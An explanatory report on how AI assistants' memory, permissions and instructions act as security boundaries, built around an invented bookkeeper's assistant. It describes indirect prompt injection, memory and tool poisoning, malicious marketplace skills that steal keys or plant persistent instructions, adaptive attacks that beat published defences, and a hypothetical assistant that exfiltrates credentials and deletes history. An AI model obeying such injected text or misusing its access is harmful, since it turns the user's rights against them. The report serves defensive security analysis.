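# Memory, Permissions and Instructions as Security Boundaries in AI Assistants

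## How an AI assistant works and what a security boundary is

An AI assistant is a language model that uses tools in a loop for a user. The model takes in text and produces more text. A program called the runtime supplies the input, reads the output and carries out actions such as searching a folder or sending an email. Many assistants also keep memories between conversations, have permission to access mailboxes and databases, and follow written instructions from whoever set them up. Researchers more often use the word "agent", which has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses it for a system that pursues goals for a user with the help of external tools.

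An attacker can exploit an assistant's memory, access rights and instructions. A false memory can steer later conversations, the assistant can use its access rights on behalf of the wrong person, and the model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. How easily this happens depends on which texts reach the model and what happens to its output before it affects the mailbox.

The example from here on is an invented assistant that works for a bookkeeper at a small firm. The firm's manager has written a page of instructions for it, including "never send mail to strangers". It keeps notes from one session (a single conversation or task) to the next. It can call five programs, known as tools, which read the bookkeeper's mail, search the firm's shared files, read the supplier ledger, send mail from the bookkeeper's address, and edit supplier records, including the bank account into which the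 firm pays each supplier. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the outside world. The tools that send mail and edit records are execution tools, and most of the damage in this example would come through them.

### One request through the loop

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to check whether a paper supplier's latest invoice matches the ledger, and to write back to the supplier. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for handling such a request as a short algorithm. The algorithm describes open-source assistants like OpenClaw, a popular program that runs on the user's own machine, but the steps fit the bookkeeper's case with little change.

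The runtime waits for an event, in this case the bookkeeper's message, though it could also be a timer going off. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the assistant. The runtime then looks up the current session's state and any memories that seem relevant. It combines these with the assistant's standing instructions and descriptions of its tools and skills (a skill is a written recipe for getting something done with tools) into a long text called the system prompt. The request becomes a second text, the user prompt. These two texts begin the message list, which the model reads. This single stream of instructions, requests, documents and memories is usually called the context window.

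The runtime then starts a loop. It hands the list to the model, the model returns a piece of text, and the runtime appends that text to the list. If the text has the form of a tool call (for example, the name of the mail-reading tool with the supplier's name as its argument), the runtime runs the tool and appends the result as well. The model then reads the longer list and produces the next piece. In the bookkeeper's case, the first pass fetches the invoice, the second fetches the ledger entry, the third sends a reply, and the fourth produces a closing line for the bookkeeper. The loop ends when the task is complete or after a fixed number of passes. The settings determine which part of the list the bookkeeper sees, so a mistake on the third pass may never appear on her screen.

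The algorithm doesn't check whether a tool call is permissible before running it, only whether the assistant has that tool. Real systems can add a permission check at this point, and a good deal of an assistant's security depends on whether they do. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same path, but says only that proposed actions "may" pass through policy checks before the tools run.

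The algorithm also ends with the reply and has no step for saving memory. Pirch and colleagues describe memory separately. The assistants they studied store it in several text files, keeping lasting lessons separate from daily notes, and condense it when the user asks or when the context window fills up. Condensing can carry a tool's error or an attacker's text into the files. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant deals with the invoice and then saves a note that the supplier has a new billing contact. Next week's session begins with a fresh context window, but the runtime finds the note and puts it into the system prompt, in the same block of text as the manager's instructions. The original email is no longer in the context window, so the assistant can't check the note against it there.

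### Where an attacker can reach the assistant

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The bookkeeper's inbox is the most exposed of these points because anyone who knows the address can write to it. The ledger's free-text fields are also part of the attack surface, as is the shared folder if clients upload files there. The mail-sending tool is included too, because an attacker could use it to extract data.

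Not everyone who can reach the assistant should have a say in what it does. In their 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that holds authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. For an assistant, a principal is more specifically a person or program on whose behalf an action happens and whose rights should decide whether it may happen. When the assistant reads the ledger to answer the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper is the principal. The supplier who sent the invoice is only a correspondent. Her email may supply facts, but it gives her no rights over the ledger. The ledger software cannot distinguish a request made for the bookkeeper from one prompted by the supplier's email, because the assistant uses the same login for both. This is the old confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party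 tricks a program into misusing rights it holds for someone else.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. The supplier's email crosses one when the runtime appends it to the message list. Calling this a boundary does not imply that anything inspects or stops the email there. Pirch and colleagues report that in many OpenClaw-style assistants, the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain. Once text is in the message list, it may therefore affect a file or an outgoing message without crossing another trust boundary.

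In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this crossing by placing instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. For the bookkeeper, the instructions might be in a passage of an attached invoice that is meant for the assistant. The runtime appends the invoice to the list, and the next tool call carries out the instructions. Software has long had ways to keep commands separate from data, but a context window mixes the two, and current models cannot reliably tell them apart, according to Pirch and colleagues.

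Chen and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm one such text could do. A developer asks an assistant to summarize the open issues on a software project, and one issue contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads a file of cloud credentials, sends it to an outside address and deletes the project's version history. Every step uses rights that the developer has, so the attack appears in the logs as a series of ordinary tool calls.

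An attacker can also use malicious data instead of instructions. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate route, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. For instance, an invoice could look normal but carry the wrong bank account number. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss it because the invoice contains none.

Unless it specifies a stronger attacker, the rest of this report assumes one who can place content where the assistant will read it but has no access to the machine, the account or the memory store. This is close to what Kim and colleagues call an external adversary, the most constrained of their three types and in their view a highly realistic one. Their user-level adversary can feed text straight into the assistant's input, and their internal adversary can reach the components inside. They classify memory poisoning,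 which means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions, under the internal adversary because they have in mind someone who manipulates the store directly. The attacker assumed here has to get the assistant to save the content. Pirch and colleagues also assume that their attackers have full knowledge of the source code and default settings. That assumption is standard in operating-system security and seems right for the bookkeeper's case too, since someone who writes to a firm's accounts address can guess that the software behind it can answer mail.

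### What makes a boundary a security boundary

A security boundary is a trust boundary where some mechanism enforces a rule that an attacker cannot get past just by choosing the content. The term comes from conventional software. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, such as the separation between two users' files. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one.

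Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* cites Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who defines a security boundary as a special form of trust boundary, a wall that code and data cannot cross unless a security policy authorizes it. The post also quotes a more cynical definition, that in practice the phrase has come to mean a trust boundary Microsoft has defended robustly for a long time. According to the post, Microsoft stopped treating User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as a security boundary before it shipped, after an internal team showed that nobody could defend it as one. Microsoft kept the prompt because it got programs out of the habit of running with administrator rights. Microsoft's criteria now list it as defence in depth, a category for features that help against a threat but may have limitations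 by design.

The ledger in the bookkeeper's assistant can sit behind a real security boundary. Suppose the ledger tool logs in with a database account that can read but not write. The database will reject any write through that account, even if an email persuades the assistant to attempt one, because the email's contents don't affect the database's permission check.

Most actions need a finer check than a login provides. A reference monitor is a small component outside the untrusted program that checks every security-relevant action. The idea dates from the early 1970s and has three conditions. The untrusted program must be unable to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough to analyse and test completely. For the assistant, this could be a short program in front of the mail tool that blocks mail to any address not on an approved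 list. If the firm later added a sixth tool that sent calendar invitations without going through this program, the program would no longer be a reference monitor.

Three questions apply to memory, permissions and instructions: who can change them, what checks the change, and whether that check still holds if the model is deceived.

Only the manager can write to the folder that holds her page of instructions, and the file server enforces this independently of the model. But the model can act on instructions from anywhere in its context window, so anyone who can email the bookkeeper can add to them, and no program checks the addition. The assistant's memory is a weaker boundary than the instructions, because the assistant writes the notes itself and the only check is the model's judgement of what to save. Permissions are the strongest of the three. The firm's administrator grants them, and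 the mail server and the database enforce them without relying on the model. However, they establish only that the assistant holds a right, not for whom it is using that right.

### A rule that only the model applies

The runtime copies the manager's rule against sending mail to strangers into the system prompt, where the model reads it, and the assistant usually writes only to people it should. Then an email arrives that appears to come from the paper supplier. The sender writes that the supplier's accounts have moved to an outside firm, gives a new address, and asks for a copy of the current statement. The attack can work without the model breaking the rule, as long as the model accepts that the new address belongs to someone the bookkeeper deals with. Whether the recipient counts as a stranger is a judgement, and the attacker has written part of the evidence for it. Once the model produces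 the tool call, the runtime sends the mail.

So the rule is not a security boundary, and vendors are fairly open about this. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the programming assistant Claude Code, describes both written instructions and saved memories as "context, not enforced configuration". It warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably and may pick arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other. One of its sample instructions, much like the manager's rule, forbids pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. For an action that must never happen, the page recommends a hook, a script that the runtime executes before a tool call and that can block the call regardless of the model's output. OpenClaw describes its own approval prompts for commands as guardrails for what the operator intends, and says users who need strong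 boundaries should isolate the assistant from the rest of the machine.

A good enough model might recognize the email as an attack, and a rule that works nearly every time is worth having, much as the Windows prompt was. But emails are free to send, so an attacker can vary the wording until one version succeeds. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make models resistant to such manipulation. This is their reading of a large literature, not a proof, but it is a sensible basis for design when the assistant can change where money goes.

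In their own tests, they tried to get four assistants (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) to send messages to people the assistants should not have contacted. Nothing outside the model checked the recipient, and all four sent the messages within three attempts. NemoClaw's network filter blocked a related attack, the fetching of arbitrary web pages, but did not stop the messages. The attackers in these trials could chat with the assistant, which gave them an advantage over an outsider who could only email it. The trials also did not measure how often a written prohibition alone would have prevented the messages.

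With the checking program in front of the mail tool, the assistant cannot send anything to the supplier's supposed new accountant, even if the model treats the email as genuine, because the program only compares the recipient's address with a list. It does not check what a message contains, so a confidential statement can still go to an approved address, which the manager did not intend. The firm also has to consider who can change the list. If the program takes its approved addresses from the supplier records, the assistant can use its fifth tool to add the stranger there and then write to him.

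## Whose instructions the assistant should follow

Suppose the assistant's context window contains two identical requests to send the March statement to a new address. The bookkeeper typed one, and the other came in an email from someone the firm has never dealt with. The assistant should act only on the bookkeeper's request, but it can't tell the two apart by their wording. Whether a source may give orders depends on facts about the firm, such as who works there and what the manager has delegated. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, call authorization a property of the deployment context, not of the text itself. They add that injected instructions seldom look malicious, because attackers write them to resemble system directives, internal notes or helpful clarifications.

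An assistant that decides which instructions to follow by their source rather than their wording needs information about where each text came from, and the firm has to know who can write to each source.

### Who can write the instructions

An assistant like the bookkeeper's takes trusted instructions from five places.

| Place | Example at the bookkeeper's firm | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
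| Developer prompt | The vendor's standing text on how the assistant should behave | The vendor |
| User request | "Check this invoice against the ledger" | The bookkeeper, and anyone else the gateway admits |
| Instruction file | The manager's page of rules | The manager, because the file server refuses everyone else |
| Skill | A downloaded recipe for reconciling accounts | Its publisher, who may be a stranger |
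| Tool description | The text that tells the model what the ledger tool does and how to call it | Whoever makes the tool or runs the server behind it |

Many assistants protect their instruction files less well than this firm does. Pirch and colleagues describe how OpenClaw-style assistants set themselves up by asking the owner questions, a step known as hatching. The answers go into text files, and the runtime adds instructions about tools and expected behaviour, usually with warnings about prompt injection. These files are stored on the machine where the assistant works, so a program it runs can edit them unless someone has locked them.

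Skills are hard to review. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill generally describes how to reach a goal rather than setting out fixed steps, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time. The same skill can therefore produce different actions from one run to the next. Some skills also include their own programs. When Pirch and colleagues wrote, marketplaces were offering more than a million skills, far more than any firm could read.

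Tool descriptions get the least attention because users rarely see them. The model reads these descriptions to learn how to call each tool, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. Kim and colleagues call this tool poisoning and list it among the attacks an outsider can carry out. Because the descriptions are part of the system prompt, the model reads the hostile text even in sessions where it never calls the tool. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that an assistant cannot distinguish a malicious tool server from a legitimate one. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion". The term fits the bookkeeper's case, where a toolmaker with no authority in the firm ends up giving orders to its assistant. Chu classified the papers alone, and nobody has checked how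 closely a second reader's classifications would match.

### The malicious skills of February 2026

In early February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported that attackers were already using skills this way. It had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Some of the skills it flagged as dangerous were carelessly written, with passwords in the code or excessive permissions, but others were clearly malicious. One publisher on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, had 314 skills, and VirusTotal judged all of them malicious.

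One of those 314 skills was presented as a tool for Yahoo Finance. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its setup instructions told users to first download and run a program from elsewhere, so the attack only required a person to believe them. On Windows the program was a trojan, and on a Mac it was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

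A few days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described five more skills, several of which worked without any such trust from the user. One hid a remote-control backdoor in a working program for checking betting odds. Another, a weather tool, provided the forecast but also sent the file holding the owner's access keys to an outside address.

Two of the five attacked the assistant's instructions directly. A skill called "wake-up" told the assistant to recruit other assistants and installed a schedule for contacting an outside server every four hours for new instructions. Whoever ran that server could keep commanding the assistant long after the owner had forgotten the skill. Another skill, "devinism", had an installer that wrote reminders into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the skill may leave those lines in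 place. The author of "devinism" presented it as a harmless demonstration, and VirusTotal thought "wake-up" might be an art project, but an attacker could use the same method to add a line telling the assistant to run commands without asking. VirusTotal recommends protecting such files like login keys, by making them read-only by default and having someone monitor and review every change.

Other counts from the same weeks also found many malicious skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub in the six days to 1 February. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the skills the security firm analysed in the first week of February were malicious. These figures come from different samples, so they can't be added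 together. VirusTotal's count relies on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read each skill and summarize its behaviour, and VirusTotal gives no error rate for it. Still, the 314 skills from one publisher are enough to show that a marketplace listing is no evidence that an assistant should follow the instructions of a skill's author.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Since all of this text ends up in one context window, developers have tried to teach models to rank it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's first such attempt, compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed that models give priority to system messages from the developer, then to the user's messages, then to anything returned by a tool.

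They divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned and the model should comply. Telling it to become a gardening helper is misaligned, and so is asking it to explain an equation from fluid dynamics, because unrelated requests count as misaligned. For aligned cases, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned cases, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

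Wallace and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report that its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and that its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI has since built the ranking into its published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction carries an authority level. The most exact statement of the ranking comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, who use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model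 could give, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the most trusted. Then, for each source in turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the bookkeeper's case, the assistant first rules out every response that sends mail to a stranger, because the manager's rule forbids it. It then rules out every response that doesn't answer the supplier, because the bookkeeper asked for an answer. If the supplier's email contains a demand to send the statement to a stranger, the assistant ignores it because no remaining response would meet it.

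The formula gives a worse result if the email asks for a change to the supplier's bank account. The manager wrote no rule about bank accounts, and a response can both answer the supplier and change the account, so the intersection is not empty. Taken literally, the formula requires the assistant to comply. Guo and colleagues can't intend this, since they call tool output untrusted and train their model to ignore instructions injected there. But a ranking only settles conflicts and doesn't establish whether the lowest source has any right to give instructions.

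OpenAI covers that gap with a separate rule. The original Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires the model by default to treat any instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information rather than as commands to follow. Wallace and colleagues had done something similar in their training data, treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

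Both the ranking and this rule depend on correct labels. The runtime marks each message with a role, and the model learns to give more weight to higher roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how ordinary training data strengthens this habit, because the model in recorded conversations nearly always obeys text labeled as a system message. The ChatInject attack exploits this by forging role markers so that tool output seems to come from a more trusted source. A skill or tool description written by a stranger gets the highest rank without any forgery because it is in the system prompt.

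More ranks might help, since a downloaded skill could then rank below the manager's page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and treats violations of the top levels as inherently more severe. Someone would still have to assign each text to the right level, and the model would still have to follow that ranking under attack. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

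### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most published defences do well against the attacks their designers tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection would do against someone who had studied the defence and was willing to devote substantial resources to breaking it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with a loop that wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

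The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the designers of most of these had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences use only the prompt: spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tool-using tasks, known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

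Separate detectors, which scan text for signs of an attack, did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the hostile action as a routine step in the user's task, required by company policy for instance, and made no obvious attempt to override anything. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such texts, because the model treats the hostile action as part of that request.

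These percentages come from tests that assumed a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on computing power, and when they attacked detectors, they fed the detector's confidence score back into the search. Someone who can only write to the bookkeeper's inbox wouldn't see that score. But the competitors often had limited information about the system too, and as a group they still succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues regard detectors as useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but unreliable against determined attackers. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed from one defence to the next.

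They also note that in earlier work on image recognition, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when the attack kept improving as the model trained. Guo and colleagues, whose co-authors include Nasr, tried something close to this on GPT-5-Mini. Each training task combined a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with an empty slot for a conflicting message and a short program to grade the response. A second model wrote the conflicting message, testing its attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them within a fixed budget. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward if it still obeyed the high-ranked instruction.

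Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, the score rose from 44% to 100%, but this test uses a fixed set of attacks, the kind of evidence Nasr and colleagues found misleading. On the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. The trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

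The adaptive tests are more informative. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout. They also recruited 127 remote workers and paid them bounties for successful attacks. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of system and task, split among the workers who broke it. In one version, a second copy of the model checked each response for violations.

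| System under attack | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 265 | 52.39 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training, with the checking model | 268 | 43.08 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training helped a good deal, since the workers tried harder and succeeded less often. But the tasks were simple conflicts between instructions, with no mailbox or ledger, and GPT-5-Mini is a small model, so the table doesn't show how often a forged invoice would succeed against the bookkeeper's assistant. It does show that a defence can look much safer when measured per attempt than per task. Only 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but more than a tenth of the tasks still ended in a successful attack.

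### Whether training can ever produce a boundary

Bhattarai and Vu argue that better training will never turn a low rate into a guarantee. They start by defining command–data separation. A system has it if its trusted part, outside the model, labels every input as either command or data under three conditions:

1. The label comes from an authenticated channel or a fixed property of how the system represents the input, never from the meaning of the text.
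2. The system can check the label before acting, and an attacker's input cannot change it.
3. Nothing labelled as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Databases can meet this standard with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately. A context window does not. Bhattarai and Vu's Theorem 3.3 says that in such a system an attacker can always forge the separation. Together with its proof, the argument runs as follows:

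1. Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes.
2. The system decides which parts are commands using only those tokens and the model's own computation. No trusted component checks a tag of origin.
3. Whatever evidence of authority the model looks for in the text, the attacker can write it too, including imitation role markers and official phrasing.
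4. A learned rule for spotting commands divides up the same range of texts that the attacker is free to search, so some attacking text will fall on the wrong side of it.
5. Therefore there is some text that, with non-zero probability, makes the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction.

They apply the same conclusion to any learned filter that reads the same stream.

The bookkeeper's assistant satisfies premise 1, and it satisfies premise 2 in the basic loop, where nothing outside the model checks origins. But designers can weaken premise 2. Guo and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Wu and others to attach a learned signal for the sender's role to each token. Someone who supplies only text can't alter that signal, so the model would have some reliable information about origin. Theorem 3.3 doesn't strictly cover this design, but the design still fails the third condition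 of the definition because nothing forces the model to act on the signal.

Premise 3 has exceptions as well. Suppose the manager's instructions carried a random 128-bit password, and the model obeyed only text that included it. An attacker would have about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing the password. Under the theorem, this counts as a forgery with non-zero probability, but the chance is too small to matter in practice. The main risk would be that someone persuades the model to comply without the password.

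The argument depends most on premise 4, which Bhattarai and Vu assert more than they prove. They give only a proof sketch, in which they call content-based rules forgeable "by construction". A filter that labels every text as data would never label an email as a command, but it would also label the bookkeeper's commands as data. So the premise can hold only for filters that let some commands through, and Bhattarai and Vu don't show that every useful filter of that kind has a weakness an attacker could find.

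The conclusion is easier to reach, and less alarming, because it claims only a "non-zero probability". Language models usually pick each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some chance, however small, so even an assistant that nobody is attacking has a non-zero probability of mailing the ledger to a stranger. The theorem doesn't establish how high that probability is. Experiments like those of Nasr and colleagues are the reason to expect it to be dangerously high.

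If its premises hold, the theorem rules out a guarantee of security. Bhattarai and Vu say this doesn't mean that every deployment will be compromised or that trained defences don't help in practice. Their reply to people who expect better-aligned models to solve the problem is more persuasive than the proof. Even a perfectly well-meaning model can't check where a passage came from if nothing in its input reliably records that.

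A missing guarantee matters more as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over a hundred attempts and about 63% over a thousand. To keep it below 1% over a thousand attempts, the firm would need to keep the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 100,000.

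If attempts aren't independent, the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose that each wording of an attack either always works or never works, and that one wording in a thousand works, so the average rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of success, the same as for sending it once, while an attacker who sends a thousand different wordings, exactly one of which works, is certain to succeed.

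The figures from Guo and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. With their average numbers of attempts and success rates per attempt, it predicts successful attacks on about 39%, 19% and 8% of tasks. The workers succeeded on 36.2%, 11.7% and 7.1%, so the formula overstates the danger for these tasks. Rounding and uneven numbers of attempts explain part of the gap. Some tasks may also have been much easier to break than others, which would cluster the successes and explain the rest.

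The 63% figure understates the danger when the attacker learns from failure, as the trained attacker in the same experiments did. The attacker also doesn't have to send all thousand attempts to the bookkeeper. If she uses a common product, the attacker can install a copy, practise on it and send her only the email that worked. An attacker without a copy has to practise on the firm itself, where someone may notice hundreds of odd emails and block the sender. The figure is therefore best read as a warning about small rates, not as a forecast for any particular firm.

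### "Do what this email asks"

The rule that emails are information and never instructions is hard to apply when the user wants the assistant to follow one. Suppose the bookkeeper opens a message from the paper supplier and tells the assistant, "Do what this email asks." The supplier wants a copy of last month's payment notice and a correction to its postal address. The email also contains a request, further down in a passage she hasn't read, for the firm to pay future invoices into a new bank account.

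If the assistant ignored all instructions in tool output, as Wallace and colleagues trained their model to do for browsing, it would be useless here. They wrote that never following lower-ranked instructions would prevent injections but badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions. OpenAI's rule applies "by default", so the user can decide otherwise.

An instruction's source still determines its authority. The email counts only because the bookkeeper said so, and the supplier could not have made it count by writing "the bookkeeper has approved this". The bookkeeper also cannot give the email more authority than she has. If the email contained an instruction to write to a stranger, the manager's rule would still forbid it.

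The source of the approval doesn't show how much she approved. She may have meant the two requests she had read, or everything in the message, perhaps including an attachment. The assistant has to work this out from a short sentence and an email that an attacker may have written, so it is again judging content.

Under Bhattarai and Vu's definition, the email stays data whatever the bookkeeper says about it, because it arrived through the data channel. It therefore can't trigger an edit to the supplier records. For her request to work, she has to command each action herself. The assistant could list the three changes it found in the email, including the new account number, and a program outside the model could wait for her to approve each one. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example policies includes a similar confirmation step for when the assistant has just read untrusted text and tries to open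 confidential files.

She would then at least see the request about the bank account. But if she approves it without calling the supplier, the change is authorized and the firm may still pay a thief.

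## Which permissions the assistant holds and for whom it uses them

The database checks what the assistant is allowed to do, but not whom it is acting for, so it accepts a new bank account for a supplier even if the bookkeeper didn't approve the change.

### Permission, authority and capability

A permission is an action that the system allows a particular account to take. For example, the assistant's database login has permission to change rows in the supplier table. Authority is broader and covers everything the holder can bring about, including through other people and programs. The assistant has no permission to pay anyone, but its authority includes redirecting payments, because the firm's payment run takes account numbers from the supplier table, which the assistant can edit.

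The paper supplier has no login at the firm, so she has no permissions there. But if her emails can get the assistant to edit the supplier table, she has authority over that table, and a full list of the firm's permissions would not show it.

A capability is a token that names an object and carries the right to use it. When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, a small number that stands for that open file. If the program passes the descriptor to another program, the descriptor both identifies the file and gives the second program the right to use it.

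In most business software, a program names an object, such as a file or a supplier number, and the system checks whether the program's account has the right to access it. These rights are called ambient authority because they apply to whatever the program does, no matter whose request it is serving. The bookkeeper's assistant has ambient authority over the ledger because the model supplies only a supplier's name, and the right to access the ledger comes from the tool's login.

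### The original confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into machine instructions, was in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also set the compiler up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

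The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy rejects several repairs inside the compiler. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. A check for SYSX would fail because the name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence, and to notice the problem, someone would have had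 to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for "switching hats" that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of rights besides file access. The rules for opening a file were also becoming too complicated. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

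Hardy preferred capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names. Hardy was not a neutral judge, since he wrote as senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout. He reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

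### The assistant as deputy

In the bookkeeper's case, an email from the paper supplier has the same role as the user's file name. It contains a request to replace the bank account in the supplier's record. The model turns the request into a call to the editing tool. The tool logs in with rights that the assistant holds for the bookkeeper's work, so the database accepts the change. As at Tymshare, every permission check worked correctly, even though the assistant used the bookkeeper's account to carry out a request from the supplier's email.

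Hardy's point about the licence applies here too. An assistant that can only read mail and write summaries can't damage the supplier records. If the administrator later adds the editing tool, reading mail becomes much riskier, even though the mail tool hasn't changed. Whoever approves the new tool would have to consider everything else the assistant reads.

Switching between sets of permissions would help the assistant less than it helped the compiler. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output from different places in its code, so a programmer could mark once which permissions each place should use. All of the assistant's tool calls come from the same model, which reads the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's email in the same context window. Suppose the firm gave the assistant two logins, one with the bookkeeper's rights and one with almost none, for handling requests from outside.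 If the model chooses the login for each tool call, an email that deceives the model can also get it to choose the wrong login.

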